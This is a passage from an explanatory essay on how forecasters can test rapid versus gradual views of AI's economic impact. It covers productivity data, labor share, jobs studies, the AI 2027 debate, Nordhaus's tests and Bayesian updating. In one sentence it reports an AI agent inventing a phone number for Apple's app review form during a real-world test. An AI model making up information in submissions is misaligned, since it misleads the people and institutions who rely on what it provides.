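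A forecaster can check the size of the hidden investment. To hide one point of growth in a given year, uncounted investment has to increase by 1 percent of GDP that year, or about $310 billion, and by as much again to hide another point the next year. Firms do not seem to be investing nearly that much. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's supplement for the winter of 2025–26, 64 percent of the firms using AI said they had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. About 15 percent had trained staff and 15 percent had built new workflows. The survey counts firms, not dollars, so it could miss heavy spending by a few giant companies. Still, the J-curve gives little reason to believe that large gains are already here but unmeasured. It gives better reason to expect large gains to come only after firms reorganize, as happened with electricity.

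A date would make the claim testable. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that AI will take five to eight years to show up in the productivity data, compared with about fifteen for computers. Messer founded an AI company, and the essay is partly a case for its business, but the prediction is more useful than most. Counting from the release of ChatGPT, it puts the break between late 2027 and late 2030. A version that people could score would be:

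*Will US nonfarm business productivity grow by an average of at least 3 percent a year from 2028 to 2031, as printed in the first BLS release to cover all four years?*

Given the year-to-year variation assumed above, someone who expects a 2 percent trend should give this a probability of about 8 percent, and someone who expects a 4 percent trend about 92 percent. A "no" would be strong evidence against Messer's timetable, though a defender could still claim that AI needs fifteen years.

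### Labor's share and profits outside technology

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, pay would make up a smaller share of firms' output. Workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since BLS records began in 1947. Hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation over the year, less than a third of the rise in productivity.

A falling labor share fits the rapid view but is weak evidence for it. The share has been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI, and economists have attributed the decline to causes ranging from imports to the growing power of large companies. Profits also tend to rise faster than wages in a boom. Rapid growth at chip companies with few employees lowers the share even if nobody loses a job.

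Profits raise a similar problem. Total corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second, according to BEA. BLS reports that nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the year, and that their productivity rose 5 percent, twice the rate for business as a whole. But nonfinancial corporations include Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies that sell AI products. BEA also measures corporate output partly by adding up profits, so high profits at chip makers directly raise the productivity figure.

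Earnings at companies that buy AI but don't sell it are more telling. Slok, whose estimate of AI's contribution to GDP is high, has also pointed to pressure on profit margins and limited productivity gains, according to EconoTimes. That suggests the gains are not reaching these companies.

However, profit margins can stay flat even when AI produces real gains. Suppose one insurer uses AI to cut the cost of handling claims by 10 percent. Its profits rise until its rivals do the same, and then competition forces all of them to lower their premiums. Profits return to normal, and customers receive the gain as cheaper insurance, which raises real GDP. AI vendors can also take part of the gain by charging more. Profits outside technology are therefore most useful as evidence early on, when a few adopters can be compared with rivals that have not caught up. A rise across a whole industry could have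 many other causes, and competition would eventually return profits to normal even if AI had produced gains.

Company surveys give a little support to the idea that some productivity gains are real. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives, who reported that AI had raised productivity. The gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived, so surveys based only on impressions will probably overstate them.

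### Jobs

Employment figures are hard to interpret because job growth also depends on how many people are looking for work. Federal Reserve governor Barr said in a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that job creation had been near zero over the past year and that the labor force had barely grown. Hours worked rose only 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. With so few new workers, weak hiring is little evidence of AI's effect unless a study compares people who are more and less exposed to it.

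The most influential study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025), uses monthly records on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. It compares employment by age group across occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for events that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak.

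Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but their earnings and hours changed no differently from those of non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

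The Census Bureau asked firms directly how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. The figures come from Tabarrok.

| Answer | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Employment decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Weighting the answers by number of employees gives much the same result. The only sign of change is among the tenth of AI-using firms where AI had taken over tasks from employees. The share of these firms saying it had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent. Since only about a fifth of all firms use AI, that 7.1 percent is roughly one firm in 700.

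These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 8 percent of American workers are aged 22 to 25 and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations. They would make up 1.6 percent of all workers, so a 13 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.2 percent. That drop would barely show up in a survey that asks each firm whether its headcount changed because of AI. The Danish comparison mainly covers people who already had jobs. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, existing employees can keep their hours and pay while graduates struggle to find work. Soto and colleagues cite research on American résumés and job postings that points to slower hiring of young workers rather than layoffs.

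The cause of the decline among young workers is disputed, though. The decline began around the end of 2022, when hardly any firms used generative AI, interest rates were rising quickly, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address this objection by comparing occupations within the same firm, which adjusts for firm-wide events. But this does not account for a firm that responds to high interest rates by cutting its junior programmers first. Carollo and colleagues raise the same timing objection about productivity. It is probably strongest for 2023 and weaker for each year since, as more firms have adopted AI.

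Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but they describe its effect on the overall labor market as small and somewhat mixed. They expect most of the transition to come later. If AI is the main cause of the fall in employment among young workers, the fall should spread to older workers and to office jobs outside technology as firms use AI more intensively. Payroll data would show this sooner than GDP would.

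## Finding the observations that separate the two views

Employment figures, benchmark scores and adoption rates help a forecaster choose between the gradual and rapid views only if the two views imply different values. For the next few years they mostly don't, as advocates of both views found when they looked for predictions on which they disagreed.

### A search for disagreement

In July 2025 Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November they and three co-authors, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan, listed their agreements in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk.

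The essay focuses on "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can do, but faster and cheaper. Both camps expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with firms handing over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems and people moving to the tasks that remain. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would mean the normal-technology view was wrong.

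All six authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best human experts on every benchmark the leading companies were then reporting. Yet none would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did when they wrote. A new benchmark record therefore fits both views, and so does a report of an AI agent botching someone's travel plans.

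The two views differ on what a record benchmark score means. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could beat people on every coding test and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that a gap exists between tests and jobs but considers it smaller, and it treats some tests as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

One of the shared expectations already looks too cautious. The six authors did not expect AI to discover new science independently by early 2029, but Todd reports that it had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. People guided some of that work, so it is debatable whether AI did it independently. The apparent error counts somewhat more against Kapoor and Narayanan, because the *AI 2027* team agreed with this part of the essay "only barely."

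The strong disagreements start later. In the essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave 2030, 2035 and 2033 as their respective median dates for strong AGI, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Narayanan said in July 2026 that reorganizing work around AI takes decades and had not really started, even in software. Much of this dispute is about what AI will be able to do, but the camps could still disagree about growth even if events settled that.

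### What each camp has measured since

The joint essay ended by promising metrics that would show early on which future was coming. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had posted no joint metrics on its blog by early October 2026. Each camp has instead published measures of the obstacle it considers most important.

Kapoor and Narayanan see the real world as the main obstacle for AI. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers give AI agents long, messy tasks outside the laboratory. The researchers' expectations about AI vary, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*. In the first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It forgot where its login details were and invented a phone number for Apple's review form, and a person had to step in once.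 The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Most of the rest was spent checking whether Apple had approved it.

A single test like this can show that a task has become possible, but not how often an agent would succeed. Narayanan and his team therefore measured reliability, which covers whether an agent gets the same result each time, handles small changes, detects its own failures and avoids irreversible damage. Over about two years of model releases from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes tasks. This is one of the most useful statements of the gradual view because a general-purpose agent that did high-stakes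 work unsupervised would contradict it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the *AI 2027* team, uses evidence from inside AI companies instead. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team used to extrapolate METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to such a system. They now give the most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the speed-up is 2-fold today, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that the speed-up will be 20-fold when the automated coder arrives.

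The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the same calculation for two other starting values that Kokotajlo considered.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Source | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04-fold | The low end of a METR study, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
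| 2-fold | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4-fold | Anthropic's survey of its own staff | 2.7 | Fall 2027 |

The choice of starting value moves the date by two and a half years, and no one has measured that value well. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also now forecast how AI would develop if it advanced as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slowed AI down, a late automated coder would not prove their forecast wrong.

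Neither measure covers what happens at ordinary firms. It is hard to get dates for that from the gradual view because its authors describe it as a way of thinking about causes, not a list of predictions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI's social effects three to five years from now are "anyone's guess." A forecaster therefore has to work out what each view implies.

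### Updating with a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if one view is true than if the other is. The rule for using it is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 percent probability that the rapid view is right, or odds of 1 to 9. This is a round number for practice, and it isn't the probability of a yes on the running question, since growth could take off in 2033. The table works through three updates using illustrative likelihoods.

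| Observation | Probability if the rapid view is right | Probability if the gradual view is right | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the rapid view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption rises by half in a year | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Productivity grows more than 4% two years in a row by the end of 2031 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 74% |
| Productivity does not do so by then | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 5% |

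For adoption, the calculation is 1/9 × 0.9/0.7 = 0.143, and odds of 0.143 are a probability of 0.143/1.143, or 12.5 percent.

Adoption changes the forecast so little because both views imply that it will keep rising. The Census adoption rate rose by 45 percent in the year to November 2026, which should not have surprised anyone who expected gradual diffusion. Rapid productivity growth would change the forecast much more because it would be very unusual under the gradual view.

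A rough calculation supports the 0.02. Suppose productivity growth varies around a 2 percent trend with the same standard deviation as before, 1.4 points. It then exceeds 4 percent in about 8 percent of years, and the chance of two such years in a row within a five-year period is about 2 percent.

But a believer in gradual diffusion might expect AI to raise the trend to 3 percent, the top of the range for an ordinary general-purpose technology. Two fast years in a row would then occur in about 18 percent of five-year periods. The likelihood ratio falls from 25 to 2.7, and the observation raises the probability of the rapid view to only 23 percent. Forecasters should therefore write down which version of the gradual view they are testing before the data arrive, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the version that gives the answer they prefer.

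The 0.5 is a judgment that allows for the rapid view being right about AI but a few years early about the economy. Someone who thinks the rapid view all but requires fast productivity growth by 2031 might use 0.8 instead. Fast growth would then raise the probability of the rapid view to 82 percent, and its absence would cut that probability to about 2 percent, both larger changes than 0.5 produces.

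### Nordhaus's tests

Before generative AI existed, the economist William Nordhaus chose a set of observations to separate the two views. His 2017 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published in a journal in 2021, defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and other information equipment can replace labor. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, firms spend a growing share of their money on the equipment as it improves. Eventually equipment does nearly all the work, including making more equipment, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below one, the need for labor limits growth, and better computers eventually have little effect on it.

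Even in the explosive case, with an elasticity of 1.25 and equipment improving by 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast only after about 70 years. Nordhaus therefore looked for signs that should appear earlier. The last column of the table shows which of these signs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research group that tracks AI's economic effects, has kept in its list.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's decision |
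|---|---|---|
| Equipment and other capital can easily replace labor | Unclear, elasticity about 1 | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Kept |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Kept |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of all capital | Yes | Kept |
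| Official figures are hiding fast productivity growth | No | Dropped, hard to measure |

Nordhaus treated the two positive results as weak. In his simulation, growth reaches 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. That share, which he measured as all income that does not go to workers, had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80 percent around 2100.

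His estimate has held up so far. Workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47.3 percent for capital on his definition. At 0.47 points a year, the remaining 32.7 points would take 70 years. But extrapolating at a constant rate is a poor way to date an acceleration. The calculation mainly shows that capital's share has risen slowly, with no obvious break.

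### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates this approach with 12 indicators. The Lab called it the Takeoff Tracker until the summer of 2026 and now calls it the Transformation Tracker. It sorts each indicator into one of four categories:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the indicator's history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from the line.
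2. It simulates many possible paths after 2019, on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and stayed flat.
3. It compares the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated values.

A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as "strong" evidence of a transformation, and a value from the 80th up to the 95th counts as "mild" evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory," and one between the 20th and the 80th is "neutral." The table shows the reading for July 1, 2026.

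| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, in TFP, in labor productivity and in energy use; capital's share of the full cost of electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild (4) | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
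| Contradictory (0) | None |

The Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation in the 12 indicators. Six are above neutral, but even if nothing had changed since 2010, about a fifth of the 12, or 2.4, would pass the 80th percentile by chance.

The two strong indicators continue trends that began well before generative AI. Nordhaus had already found, in data ending by 2015, that capital's share of income and intellectual property's share of the capital stock were both rising. Because the simulations hold the trend flat from 2010, a steady rise is enough to count as strong evidence. For example, a share that grows by 0.3 points a year and rarely strays more than a point from its trend line would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. That would put it in the top category even if ChatGPT had no effect.

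The Lab chose this deliberately so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. That makes sense if AI is the latest stage of a long shift from labor to machines that began with computers. But counting the trend doesn't help decide whether the shift is about to speed up, because the gradual view also implies that the trend will continue. The likelihood ratio for each of the two strong indicators is therefore close to 1. Of the ten others, four are above neutral, compared with two expected by chance. If the ten were independent, four or more would be above neutral by chance about 12 percent of the time, and the actual probability is probably higher because several of them move together.

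The interest rate indicator has a different problem, which is that economists disagree about which way AI should move rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects rates to rise, both for the reason Chow and colleagues gave and because capital will earn more. In other economic models, safe rates fall, and bond yields fell around the release of major AI models. The Lab excluded Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because its direction was unclear, and the same standard would exclude interest rates. An earlier version of the Lab's tracker classed the interest rate signal as neutral, with the same explanatory note, so the change to mild probably reflects a small move across the 80th percentile.

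Two of the neutral indicators separate the views better than either of the strong ones. They estimate the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital, including those at every supplier. If that share approached 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making more machines with almost no human labor in the supply chain, which is the mechanism behind explosive growth. The share for electronics has been flat or slightly falling.

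### Ten observations, from early to late

The table applies the same test to ten observations. The dates are approximate and the likelihood ratios are illustrative. If the observation occurs, a ratio above 1 favors the rapid view and a ratio below 1 favors the gradual view.

| Observation | If the gradual view is right | If the rapid view is right | Views diverge by | Likelihood ratio | How it could mislead |
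|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on nearly all of 2025's benchmarks | Expected | Expected | Never | 1 | High scores look like the ability to do whole jobs |
| Job losses in exposed occupations reach workers over 35 | Mostly beginners suffer | Mid-career staff lose jobs too | 2028 | 2 | A recession could do the same |
| AI investment falls by a fifth or more in a year | Quite possible | Unlikely | 2028 | 0.4 | Lenders can pull out even if AI works |
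| A leading AI company no longer needs human programmers | Unlikely before the 2030s | Likely | 2029 | 3 | Companies may exaggerate, and other industries may not follow |
| Firms outside technology let AI agents work for days without checking them | Rare, and only for low-stakes work | Common in insurance, accounting and similar fields | 2029 | 5 | Showcase projects are not routine use |
| Productivity surges in most sectors that adopted AI late | In the 2030s or later | Within a few years | 2030 | 8 | One sector can surge by chance |
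| Labor's share of income falls several points below its trend | Slow decline continues | Sharp drop | 2030 | 3 | High profits at chip makers |
| Productivity grows more than 4% two years in a row | Very rare | About an even chance | 2031 | 25 (about 3 if the gradual trend is 3%) | Layoffs in a slump raise output per hour |
| GDP grows at least 5% two years in a row | Very rare | Possible | 2031 | 10 | Rebound from a deep slump |
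| Capital's share of the full cost of electronics heads toward 100% | Roughly flat | Rises steeply | After 2031 | 20 | Scarce chips can also produce high profits |

The strongest evidence comes last, when it is least useful for planning. The most valuable observations for the next three years are therefore those in the middle of the table, which are less ambiguous than benchmarks and available earlier than GDP data.

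**Unsupervised work** begins when a firm stops paying people to check what AI does, so it directly affects how much AI saves. Narayanan claims that unsupervised general-purpose agents cannot yet handle high-stakes work, which implies that unsupervised work will stay rare for some time. The evidence should come from ordinary customers, because AI companies' demonstrations are hard to judge. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in AI as Normal Technology that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Even so, they took the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

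Good evidence that AI will soon reshape the economy would be an insurer that cut its claims reviewers while its error rate held steady, or a vendor that agreed to pay for its AI agents' mistakes. Another sign would be an end to the weekend drop in businesses' AI use, which still appears in Ramp's spending data.

**Late-adopting sectors.** Both views are consistent with programmers and consultants adopting AI first, so further gains there do little to distinguish the views. A surge in retail, construction or nursing homes by 2030 would be much harder to reconcile with gradual diffusion, especially if firms had reorganized around AI to get it. But when a forecaster watches many sectors, some may surge for unrelated reasons. If each of eight late sectors independently has a 10 percent chance of such a surge, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. The table's threshold is therefore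 a surge in most of them. The forecaster should also fix the list now, for example as every large sector below the national adoption rate at the end of 2026, to avoid the temptation to add whichever sector has just had a good year.

A fall in AI investment would be evidence against the rapid view for two reasons. Companies that could sell far more AI services than they can supply would be unlikely to stop building, and fewer chips would slow AI progress. The second reason holds even if the cause is a credit squeeze unrelated to how well AI works. Suppose the chance of a one-fifth fall by the end of 2028 is 15 percent if the rapid view is right and 35 percent if the gradual view is right. Such a fall would then cut a 10 percent probability of the rapid view to 4.5 percent, while the absence of one would raise that probability only to 12.7 percent. Spending can also fall because chips have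 become cheaper, so the forecaster should check whether total computing power is still growing.

**Older workers.** Payroll data already provide some early evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extends the study of young workers to April 2026, using data from 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people when ChatGPT appeared. Since then, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations is still growing, by 1.1 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed. The Lab finds weak signs of the same pattern in workers up to age 34.

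Among young workers, employment has done worse in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but it shows no clear relationship with how often people use AI as a collaborator. This fits the idea that AI is replacing beginners, though other causes remain possible. The Lab reports that the decline remains after adjusting for interest rates and remote work, but it also cites a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. If the pattern spreads to workers over 35 in the next two years, remote work will be a less convincing explanation. I give the observation a ratio of only 2 because the gradual view allows for large changes in a few occupations.

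### Mistakes in using the evidence

The most common mistake is to count related signals as if they were independent. Suppose the Census Bureau, a survey of workers and Ramp's card data all show adoption rising by half. A forecaster who applies the likelihood ratio of 1.3 to each report raises the probability of the rapid view from 10 to 19 percent. Ten such reports would raise it to 58 percent, although they all describe the same increase and together justify little more than 12.5 percent.

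Multiplying the ratios in the late rows of the table would be the same mistake with larger numbers. The ratios for fast productivity growth and fast GDP growth multiply to 250, which would raise a 10 percent probability to 97 percent. But GDP growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked, so once productivity has surged, a surge in GDP is no longer very surprising. The forecaster should estimate how probable the GDP surge is under each view, given that productivity has already surged. If that is 0.6 under the rapid view and 0.4 under the gradual view, the second ratio is only 1.5, and the GDP surge raises the probability from 74 to 81 percent.

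Another mistake is to treat a crash in share prices as a refutation of the rapid view. Suppose AI shares have a 35 percent chance of halving by the end of 2028 if the rapid view is right and a 50 percent chance if the gradual view is right. The first figure is well above zero because investors can overpay for a technology that works. A crash then lowers the probability of the rapid view from 10 percent to about 7 percent. If AI investment also falls, the probability should drop further, but by less than the 0.4 in the table implies, because falling share prices make it harder to pay for new data centers.

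How strongly unremarkable economic statistics count against the rapid view depends on when that view implies they should change, though people treat them as proof that nothing is happening. With the 85 and 95 percent likelihoods used earlier for unremarkable productivity figures in 2026, these lower a 10 percent probability of the rapid view only to 9 percent. If productivity has still not surged by the end of 2031, the probability falls to 5 percent. In November 2025 even the *AI 2027* authors expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did then, so both camps predicted ordinary statistics at the end of 2026.
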